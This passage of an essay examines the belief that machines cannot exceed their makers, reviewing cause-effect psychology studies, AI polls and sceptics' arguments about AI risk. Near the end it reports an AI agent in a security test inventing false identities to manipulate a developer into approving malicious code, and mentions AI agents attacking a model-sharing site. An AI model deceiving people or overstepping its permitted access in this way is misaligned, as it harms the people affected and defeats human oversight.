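Another habit is to expect a cause to match its effect in size. LeBoeuf and Norton (2010), in *Consequence-Cause Matching*, gave 129 students a story about Adam, whose computer crashed the day before a major paper was due. In one version, the professor refused an extension, and Adam failed the class and lost a job offer. In the other, the professor agreed and all went well. The students then chose between two causes of the crash, a malicious virus affecting computers worldwide and a badly installed cooling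 fan. The professor's decision reveals nothing about why the computer crashed, but students were more likely to choose the virus if Adam had lost the job. The researchers found the same pattern in other stories. (LeBoeuf and Norton published the final version of the paper in 2012.)

| Event and number of students | The "large" cause | Chose it after a large consequence | Chose it after a small consequence |
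|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crash (129) | A virus, not a fan | 73% | 56% |
| Assassination of a fictional president (74) | A conspiracy, not a lone gunman | 76% | 54% |
| Assassination of John F. Kennedy (224) | A conspiracy | 75% | 64% |
| Disease in a zoo (130) | A bear, not a rabbit | 36% | 20% |

The last example is the oddest because it involves literal size. All the animals caught the disease in both versions, and only the number that died differed.

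These shifts are modest and don't show a rule that people always follow. Most students blamed the rabbit even when most of the animals had died. The statistical evidence is also weak, since all four differences are close to the usual threshold for significance. If the true difference in the computer story is 17 points, a repeat of the experiment with the same number of students would reach that threshold only about half the time.

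LeBoeuf and Norton think people match causes to consequences partly because it makes the world seem predictable. Before reading Adam's story, some students wrote about a time when life had been unpredictable, and others about a time when it had been predictable. Among those who wrote about unpredictability, 44% chose the virus after the large consequence and 20% after the small one. Among those who wrote about predictability, 43% and 41% did, so the matching had disappeared. In another experiment, 148 students read the version in which Adam lost the job. Of those who had just watched a clip from *The Simpsons* in which tiny actions in the past have huge results, 44% chose the virus, compared with 59% of those who had watched a different clip. That difference could be chance, but it suggests that people can stop matching causes to consequences when they have another model of causes in mind.

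People expect causes to match their effects in complexity as well as size. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, gave 286 people short accounts of events, such as a university having a great year, with one or three supporting details. On a nine-point scale of how complex a satisfying explanation would need to be, people gave the longer accounts 5.59 and the shorter ones 4.95. People may simply have thought that a longer story calls for a longer answer, so in a further study of 253 people the researchers kept the number of details the same but made some accounts harder to explain by mixing good news with bad. The ratings were 5.67 for the mixed accounts and 5.15 for the others.

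When 201 other people wrote their own explanations, they used about 31 words for the complex events and 26 for the simple ones, but named about the same number of causes. In a study where 523 people rated explanations written by others, they found more complex explanations more satisfying for both kinds of event, especially for complex events.

Lim and Oppenheimer also cite research in which people, including six-year-olds, assumed that a machine with more functions must have more complex parts. This assumption is often true of kitchen appliances. But AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself and adjusting its weights, a procedure that takes only a few lines to describe. That may feel too simple to explain superhuman Go, just as natural selection can feel too simple to explain an eye.

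Children also tend to choose causes of the same kind as the effect. In one study in *Causal reasoning without mechanism*, 75% of 88 children chose a mechanical cause for a mechanical effect, 76% a chemical cause for a chemical effect, and 69% an electromagnetic cause for an electromagnetic one. Adults gave similar answers. If people apply the same habit to minds, they will find it hard to believe that electrical switching could produce thought, whether or not it can.

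### Infants on who makes order

In *Early understandings of the link between agents and order* (2010), Newman, Keil and colleagues studied whether infants expect order to come from an agent, a person or something else that acts on purpose. Infants watched a ball roll towards some blocks, which a screen then hid. When the screen came down, the blocks were either tidier or messier. Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them, and twelve-month-olds looked longer when a plain ball seemed to have tidied the blocks. When the ball had eyes and seemed to move by itself, they looked equally long at both outcomes. Seven-month-olds showed no clear pattern. A version that compared a human hand with a mechanical claw gave similar results for the older infants.

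The researchers also tested children aged four to six. According to Yale Scientific's *Through the Eyes of Children*, the children thought a person could make a room tidier or messier, but wind blowing through a window could only make it messier. They had great difficulty explaining why, and mostly described the arrangement in front of them. Newman suggests this intuition may make arguments for intelligent design attractive, but he warns that the experiments neither support nor refute intelligent design.

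The infants' expectation is weaker than the causal adequacy principle. It requires order to come from an agent, but the agent need not have as much order or skill as the result. This expectation could still lead someone who sees a skilful program to look for the person who put the skill in and overlook the millions of games the program played.

Adults make the same inference, but they drop it when they know of another cause. *Entropy, order and agency* (Schachner and Kim, 2018) reports a preregistered experiment in which 60 adults saw a staircase whose steps were xylophone bars. A curtain then covered the staircase and a tune played. Participants judged whether a ball had rolled down the steps or a cartoon character called Fred had played them, on a scale from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred).

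When the bars ran in order from high to low, a rolling ball would play a descending scale, and people who heard one leaned towards the ball (−0.72). When the bars were jumbled, people who heard the same scale leaned towards Fred (+1.07). People also leaned towards Fred (+1.2) when the bars were in order but the tune was jumbled, because a rolling ball couldn't have played it. So people inferred an agent when they could see no other way for the notes to have come about, whether or not the notes were in order.

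Somebody must have put the bars in order, but that person could have sorted them by length without being able to play or sing a scale.

### Where these expectations are reliable

Property transmission works well for heat. A hot stone dropped into a bucket of cold water can't make the water hotter than the stone was. It also works for copying, since a photocopy can't restore a line missing from the original, and for teaching by rote, since a pupil who memorises a teacher's list of dates will also memorise any mistakes in it.

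In a collision, an effect can exceed its cause in speed but not in energy. Suppose a 9-kilogram ball moving at 1 metre per second hits a stationary 1-kilogram ball head-on, and no energy is lost. The light ball will move off at 1.8 metres per second, nearly twice the heavy ball's original speed, but it will receive only 1.62 of the heavy ball's 4.5 joules of energy. The expectation that an effect can't exceed its cause is reliable for conserved quantities such as energy, and people may extend it to qualities that aren't conserved, such as speed or skill.

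The intuition behind the principle is misleading when a process has another source to draw on. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker can turn a whisper into a howl, because the sound loops repeatedly through an amplifier powered by the mains. Selection can also create order without an agent. On some beaches, waves sort the pebbles by size, which would presumably surprise the infants in Newman and colleagues' experiment.

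Long computations are even further from everyday experience. A person playing ten games of Go a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many as AlphaGo Zero did in three days. Nobody has watched a beginner practise for that long, so our sense of how far a beginner can get without a good teacher is a poor guide to what such a program can learn.

### What people believe about AI

The everyday version of the designer reading is the belief that AI "only does what it was programmed to do". There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many people believe this, but some studies have measured related beliefs.

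*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, January 2026) reports survey results showing that few people understood that a chatbot produces its answers from statistical patterns, instead of retrieving stored knowledge or following programmed rules. A common mistake was to think that it looks answers up in a database. Using chatbots didn't seem to help much, since 49% of users knew that chatbots can make things up, compared with 52% of non-users. Anyone who believes that a chatbot uses a database will naturally conclude that it can't give an answer that nobody has already written down. That is close to the designer reading, except that the limit is what people have stored and not what the programmers know.

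*U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* reports on a quiz in which the Allen Institute for AI asked 1,547 American adults 20 true-or-false questions about what AI can do and how people use it. Passing took 12 correct answers, and only 16% passed. Someone guessing by coin toss would pass about 25% of the time. So unless many people left questions blank, respondents must have held mistaken beliefs, not just lacked knowledge.

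There is still little research on how pupils think of AI. A literature review, *Myths, Mis- and Preconceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, screened 591 studies and found only 25 that reported original data on this among learners in formal education. Most of the 25 came from Europe and North America.

Children who say that AI is programmed don't necessarily mean that this limits it. In *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025), some pupils said that AI can reason because it is programmed. A girl in grade 5 said that AI is "programmed with knowledge", which suggests that its knowledge comes from its designers. A girl in grade 7 said that it is "programmed to recognize patterns in data", which leaves open that it might find patterns its programmers never noticed. Older children were more likely to mention training data and to recognise that AI doesn't simply follow rules written in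 advance. A survey that asked only whether AI does what people program it to do would count both girls as agreeing, although only one of them described a limit. Lovelace's sentence about the Analytical Engine is ambiguous in the same way.

Some teaching may encourage the stronger belief. ASCD's *Hey Alexa Show Us How You Work* describes lessons in which children trained a computer to tell funny messages from serious ones and drawings of unicorns from drawings of narwhals. It reports, as a success, that the children came to see such devices as "only as smart as their programming". A six-year-old described the lesson more accurately, saying that at first "I didn't really know that computers got taught". The children had trained the computer with examples, which shows that a programmer needn't write the answers.

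A chapter on AI myths in a Runestone Academy textbook says that AI may surpass people in narrow tasks but "is not equipped to outsmart human ingenuity". As a general statement, this is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of 2026. The textbook does have a real misconception to correct, though, because press reports often exaggerate what robots can do and some primary school pupils already think voice assistants are smarter than people.

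### A study that would connect the two

These studies show that people have habits that could support the causal adequacy principle, and that many misunderstand AI. They don't show that the habits cause the misunderstanding, or that either makes people less worried about AI. The experiments on causes didn't measure views on AI risk, and it isn't clear whether any other study has measured both those views and belief in the principle in the same people.

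A suitable study would begin with questions about causes that don't mention machines, such as whether anything can produce something better than itself, whether two parents who are bad at mathematics can have a brilliant child, and whether a simple process can produce an intricate object. Some questions should be worded the other way round, to catch people who agree with everything. Participants would then say whether a program can beat its author at a game, how capable they expect AI to become, and how dangerous they think it is.

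The study should include separate questions about capability and danger, because someone may expect machines to be very capable and still think they are safe. It should also record education, religion and knowledge of computing, any of which might affect both sets of answers. With about 800 people, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.1.

A correlation wouldn't show which belief came first. People who already think AI is harmless might accept the principle because it supports their view. The researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to three groups before asking them about AI. One group would read how a program learns through self-play, another only that such a program had beaten its makers, and the third something unrelated. This would take a larger sample, probably several thousand people.

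If doubts about AI risk depend on the principle, the explanation of self-play should make people expect more capable machines and worry more about them, especially people who agreed with the principle at the start. Schachner and Kim's results suggest that the explanation should have a larger effect than the news alone, because it gives people another way to account for the skill. If people accepted that a program can beat its author but were no more worried, their doubts would probably rest on something else, such as a belief that machines have no aims of their own.

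## Which doubts about AI risk rest on the principle

Writers who doubt that AI is dangerous usually give reasons, so we can check which reasons depend on the causal adequacy principle. A few writers state the principle or something close to it, but the doubts of many others don't depend on it.

A writer for Android Central gives an everyday version of the designer reading, saying that it's all code and "the only thinking and learning being done is by the ...". But AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any human player in three days of training, and its programmers did not become that good themselves.

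The philosopher Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe argue in a 2022 book that machines will never rule the world. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), they hold that a machine can't have a will and that every AI application rests on human intentions, even when the intention is to produce random output. Samuel made much the same argument to Wiener. But although DeepMind's engineers intended AlphaGo Zero to win at Go, they didn't intend its particular moves, which they didn't know in advance.

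Landgrebe and Smith also argue that human intelligence is too complex to model mathematically, so nobody can engineer its equal. They assume that people can build only what they can model. Animal breeding is a counterexample, because breeders produced new breeds long before anyone knew about genes.

### Dembski on the order of being

William Dembski, the intelligent design advocate who developed the conservation of information, wrote a long essay against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that would match and then exceed people at every kind of thinking. In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, he asks whether a created thing can exceed its creator "in its very order of being", and not just at particular tasks.

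Dembski accepts that a machine can outdo its designer at particular tasks. Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculating machine may have done some arithmetic better than he could, but nobody would say that it ranked above him. Dembski also accepts that students can surpass their teachers, as Isaac Newton surpassed Isaac Barrow, because a student brings talents that the teacher didn't supply. He identifies three main cases in which people speak of a creation exceeding its creator in order of being: Satan's rebellion against God, Darwinian evolution and AGI. In his view, humans are "clearly the greater in relation to technology", and belief in AGI reverses the natural order.

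No match result could refute this, because Dembski has already allowed machines to win matches. But it also can't show that AGI is impossible, since he defines AGI by what it can do, and a machine might do everything people can do and still rank below them. To rule out such a machine, he needs arguments about ability, and he offers several.

One doubt is that machines are narrow. Dembski quotes Descartes, who thought that human intelligence was a universal instrument, while a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for every action. A chess program doesn't play Minecraft, and joining two programs wouldn't show us how to build one that could learn any game. The doubt still has some force. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he says that current systems are worse than humans at almost everything.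 He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He adds that it does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did, so the narrowness is shrinking.

Dembski also points out how much data machines need. A child who heard 200 words a minute, day and night, would have heard about a billion by the age of ten, whereas language models learn from hundreds of billions. He is right that machines learn less efficiently than people, but this did not stop AlphaGo Zero from becoming better at Go than any person.

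His most ambitious argument is that a language model needs a constant supply of new information from people, whom he calls its "oracles". His mathematical reason is that creativity always adds a dimension, while a neural network works in a space with a fixed, finite number of dimensions. He therefore thinks the network can only blend what is already there and will drift towards a mediocre average.

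A fixed number of dimensions is much less limiting than it sounds. A black-and-white photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space with a million dimensions, one for each pixel's brightness. That space includes every black-and-white photograph of that size that anyone will ever take. A network also does more than average its examples; the average of two proofs, for instance, usually isn't a proof.

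Dembski supports his argument with research on model collapse. He is right that a model learning from other models' output needs something to correct it, but that doesn't have to be a person. The results of finished games corrected AlphaGo Zero, and a proof checker can correct a model in mathematics. Dembski also draws a comparison with students, but if Newton could surpass Barrow because he brought something that Barrow hadn't given him, a program can surpass its programmers by using what it learned from its own games.

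### Bringsjord's levels of machine

Selmer Bringsjord, who directs an AI laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, bases his doubt on the theory of computation. In Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), he rejects the prediction that machines as clever as people will build cleverer machines, which will build cleverer ones still. He calls this mathematically impossible, because "a machine at one level cannot create a machine at another level". In his view, machines can only get faster, and he doesn't count speed as intelligence, since nobody thinks less of Rembrandt for spending months on a painting.

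Computer scientists do rank machines by the problems they could solve with unlimited time. An ordinary computer with as much memory as it wants is at the highest level that anyone knows how to build, and some problems are beyond even that. In 1936 Turing proved, in effect, that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof is short:

1. Suppose such a program exists, and call it H.
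2. Write a program D that reads the text of any program, asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own text, and then does the opposite. If H answers "it stops", D runs forever. If H answers "it runs forever", D stops.
3. Give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D is wrong, so H can't exist.

This is true of every program, whoever or whatever wrote it. A machine can't get around it by writing a cleverer program, and Bringsjord is right to that extent.

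But a program can improve enormously without getting around it. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman Go in three days. Throughout training, it remained the same class of machine and ran the same number of simulations for each move, while only its network's parameters changed.

Bringsjord's claim is false at lower levels. A device that can print only one fixed page is about as weak as a machine can be, but that page could be a program that makes an ordinary computer unbeatable at noughts and crosses.

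Bringsjord also believes that human minds are above any computer. He argues that mathematicians reason about infinite sets, while an algorithm must be finite. But mathematicians' proofs are finite too, and the program Lean can check proofs about infinite sets one step at a time. He challenged his opponents to produce AI that makes meaningful contributions to mathematics, and added, "it's never happened". AI systems have since settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. He might answer that people will still have to invent the new axioms needed for very large infinities. Perhaps they will, but that ability wouldn't help them switch off a machine.

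Some of his other examples went out of date sooner. He said that a machine could "absolutely not" turn a single sentence into a coherent 500-word story, which chatbots now do routinely. The philosopher Angus Menuge, who also thinks that machines lack essential human powers, mentions in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (Menuge, 2025) that GPT-4 turned Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes into a Shakespearean play.

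In the abstract of an earlier paper, Bringsjord (2011) and his co-authors compared belief in runaway machine intelligence to a poor sort of religion. As evidence against it they counted directly perceived facts, such as that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use language. By that standard, what anyone can now observe of chatbots should count as some evidence for the belief.

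### Chollet and the billions of brains

François Chollet, who created the neural network software Keras, made a more careful argument in 2017. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that no human brain, on its own, can design an intelligence greater than itself. He called this "a purely empirical statement", because none of the billions of past human brains has done it.

Mind Matters then asks about our inability to design "an intelligence", dropping the words "single" and "on its own". Chollet needed those words because he thought that civilisation as a whole might well create machines more intelligent than any one person. He therefore accepted the designer reading for individuals but rejected it for humanity. He was arguing against the *intelligence explosion*, the idea that a machine slightly smarter than people could quickly build a much smarter one. He expected such a machine to be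 no more capable of this than one of us.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the term "seed AI" for a machine of that kind, answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In another part of the reply he explains Laplace's rule of succession, which is useful for seeing what Chollet's billions of failures are worth. If we know nothing about a coin except that it has come up heads M times and tails N times, the rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as

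(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

If each brain is a coin toss and designing a greater intelligence is heads, then no heads in ten billion tosses puts the chance for the next brain at about one in ten billion. But this assumes that every toss is alike, and nearly all the brains Chollet counts belonged to people who never saw a computer, let alone tried to program one to think. Someone could have made the same calculation about aeroplanes in 1902, since billions of people had lived and died without flying one.

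Yudkowsky objects that we can't find the limits of intelligence by looking at the best humans. The cleverest chimpanzees can't build rockets, but humans have reached the Moon. No human could have reinvented Go alone and then beaten the masters, yet AlphaGo Zero did it in three days. He also questions whether a civilisation must outdo a single mind. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who chose their moves together online with the help of four strong players.

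These examples refute the general rule, but they all come from games or from evolution. Go is much easier to simulate and score than science. Yudkowsky said he saw no strong reason why a machine couldn't overtake human science in the same way, which is weaker than showing that it can.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites an assessment by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, probably in large part because AI now helps to build them. People are still involved, as Chollet expected, but he also expected progress to stay roughly linear. Since 2024, the length of software task that the best systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months, which is an eightfold to sixteenfold increase each year.

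### Doubts about method and speed

Other sceptics don't need any principle about causes. After Anthropic employees said that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people, the computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026) that "we have no idea how to create such machines", that they may not be possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. He calls the hope that models will program better versions of themselves an old trope that lets people avoid the technical details.

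Newport's claim is about what engineers know how to do, and evidence could show it to be wrong. He doesn't say that people can't make something better than themselves, and he lists systems that beat humans at games among AI's most impressive achievements. His claim would become the designer reading only if he added that nobody can build what they don't already understand, which isn't true of anything selection produces.

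His forecast is hard to assess because informed opinion about what AI can't do has been changing quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought it would take another decade to make AI agents work. Two months later, after trying some new agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026) reports that later in September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

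Newport also sees risks in AI. That summer, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. He blames OpenAI for removing restrictions from an ordinary technology and running it with poor containment. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this sort and wants governments to intervene.

Williams, a philosopher, defends what he calls responsible AI scepticism. Responsible sceptics doubt three predictions: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans, and that these systems will transform the world almost at once. They think all this will be slower and more uneven. As Williams defines it, the position doesn't assume that human abilities depend on anything mysterious that machines couldn't have, so it doesn't rest on the causal adequacy principle.

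One common reason for expecting slower progress is that speeding up part of a job doesn't speed up the rest. Suppose AI makes 90% of research work a hundred times faster and doesn't affect the other 10%, such as waiting for experiments to finish. A project that took 100 days would then take 10 days for the slow part and 0.9 for the fast part, making it about nine times faster overall. Yudkowsky accepts the general point, and guessed in 2017 that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fifty times. But that would still fit fifty years of progress into one, so the strength of this objection depends on how much the bottlenecks slow the work.

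Another reason is that people take time to adopt new technology. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how we live, and hospitals and courts won't reorganise as soon as a better model comes out. Slow adoption may hold back harm as well as benefit where the harm depends on wide use. It gives less protection against computer attacks, which can harm people who haven't adopted the technology.

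Another dispute is about goals. Patel thinks AI can improve itself because researchers can measure progress, for instance by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objects that somebody has to define a good measure first, and that this is most of the work. She is asking where the evaluation signal comes from, which is a reasonable question about the total cause and doesn't assume that the designer must already have the ability.

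Williams doesn't think any of these arguments is decisive. He notes that sceptical forecasters have done badly. In 2022 a group with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. He concludes that the sceptics may be right about speed and scale, but that even in their best arguments they don't dispute the direction.

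### Machines that only copy thought

Menuge's doubts concern the soul. He grants that language models produce work that would take intelligence if a person did it unaided, but denies that they have the powers a person would use to do it. He lists five such powers: insight into truth, awareness of where one's own reasoning is leading, free will, grasp of necessary truths, and creativity that goes beyond recombination.

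On insight, he argues that a model is right only by accident. It may learn from good examples that "if P then Q" and "P" together give "Q", but if its training text had been full of fallacies, it would have learned those the same way. He compares the model to a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. By contrast, a logic student who has understood why the rule works won't give it up, however much bad reasoning she reads.

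That may be a good account of understanding, but as a guide to what machines can do, it leaves out proof checkers. A system that has Lean check every step doesn't get its proofs right by luck, regardless of how much it understands.

Menuge's fifth power is closer to the principle. He says models can recombine the products of human creativity "in amazing ways" but can't find anything that isn't derived from what already exists. If the proofs of 2026 count as recombinations, recombining can solve problems that the people who supplied the pieces couldn't. If they don't, machines have already made the kind of discovery he rules out.

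*What Have We Even Been Doing This Whole Time?* (Catholic Insight, 2026), an essay on AI and the image of God, separates thought from performance completely. Its example is a baseball signed by the player Pete Rose. A machine might duplicate the ball down to the last molecule, but the duplicate wouldn't carry Rose's signature, because he wouldn't have signed it. The writer thinks the same is true of reason, so a machine can pass every test that a thinking person passes and still be only a copy. On this view, it would be irrelevant if an AI instructor got better test results than a human teacher, because it still wouldn't be educating anyone.

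This view doesn't need the causal adequacy principle, since it depends on what thinking is, not where it comes from. It also sets no limit on what machines can do, because an imitation of thinking could have the same effects as thinking, just as a good forged signature on a cheque can empty an account.

### What the polls ask

Most Americans seem to have little trouble imagining the danger of AI. In the October 2025 YouGov survey that Android Central discusses, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity.

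A CNN poll of 1,206 adults in September 2026 asked how they felt about the possibility that AI will one day surpass human intelligence. The Korean news site iNews24 reports that 88% were worried and 12% hopeful (Kim, 2026, *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*). These figures don't show how many people expect it to happen.

Later that month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. They worried much more about people using AI to harm others, a danger that doesn't require machines to surpass anyone. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll in October said AI was developing "too fast".

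The wording makes a large difference. When YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, 41% said they were and 45% said they weren't.

People can also worry about AI without having a high opinion of present machines. Gallup found in 2026 that Americans increasingly see AI as comparable to people at tasks such as driving or giving medical advice, but they still rated it worse than people on every task Gallup had also asked about in 2023.

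None of these questions mentions causes or designers. Someone who told YouGov that AI probably won't escape human control might believe that a machine can't surpass its makers, or they might trust the engineers, expect strict laws, or think that progress will stall. So we can't tell from these answers whether such people accept the principle or whether the worried majority rejects it.

### From the principle to safety

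An argument from the principle to safety would have to go something like this:

1. A machine can't exceed its makers.
2. A machine that can't exceed its makers can't escape their control or do them great harm.
3. So people needn't fear the machines they make.

If "exceed" means doing better at a task, the first premise is false, as Buro's own games against Logistello show. If it means having a higher order of being, or a quality of another kind, the first premise may be true. Pruss's restricted principle, which covers only differences of kind, might support it. But the second premise then fails, because a malaria parasite ranks far below a person on any traditional scale, yet malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

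The argument looks sound only if "exceed" changes its meaning between the two premises. A machine is dangerous because of what it can do. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which an Anthropic agent, in an unusually permissive security test, invented false identities and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code. No known harm resulted, but the code would have affected anyone who ran it in the same way whether or not the agent understood what it was doing.

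Dembski himself gives examples of this kind. He cites the films *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe*, in which nobody can call back a bomber once it has its orders, and the DAO, an investment fund run by automatic contracts. A hacker took about $50 million from the fund because the contracts carried out their instructions as written. Like Wiener's bottle factory, these systems are dangerous because people can't correct them in time, not because they rank above anyone.

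*on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a response to Chollet, dismisses talk of computers as a new species but accepts, without contradiction, "a nontrivial chance of creating a technology that may eventually destroy us".

A defender of the principle can argue that some abilities require consciousness. Bringsjord says that nobody could write a great novel without knowing what it feels like to be someone else. If planning a war or running a laboratory also required consciousness, then a machine that couldn't be conscious couldn't do those things, and a principle about kinds would limit the danger after all. But this is a separate claim about each ability, and people have to test it by seeing what machines can do, including for chess, conversation and mathematical proof, which have all been said to require consciousness.

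Rejecting the principle removes one argument for safety, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. We still have to weigh everything else. Yudkowsky, who is far more worried than most, begins his reply to Chollet by warning that a bad argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument, and he says he isn't making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

An example with invented numbers shows how much doubt can remain without the designer reading. Suppose a disaster requires three things: machines that far exceed people at the abilities that matter, goals in those machines that people didn't intend, and a failure to stop them in time. Someone who believes the designer reading might give the first a 5% chance. If she gives each of the others a 30% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the risk is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45%. If she then drops the designer reading and raises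 the first figure to 80%, the risk becomes 7.2%, sixteen times as high.

A friend who changes their mind in the same way, but gives the other two steps only a 1% chance each, ends up at 0.008%. Both were wrong about the principle, and correcting that mistake multiplied each estimate by sixteen. Their estimates still differ by a factor of 900 because they disagree about what machines will aim at and whether people can stop them.
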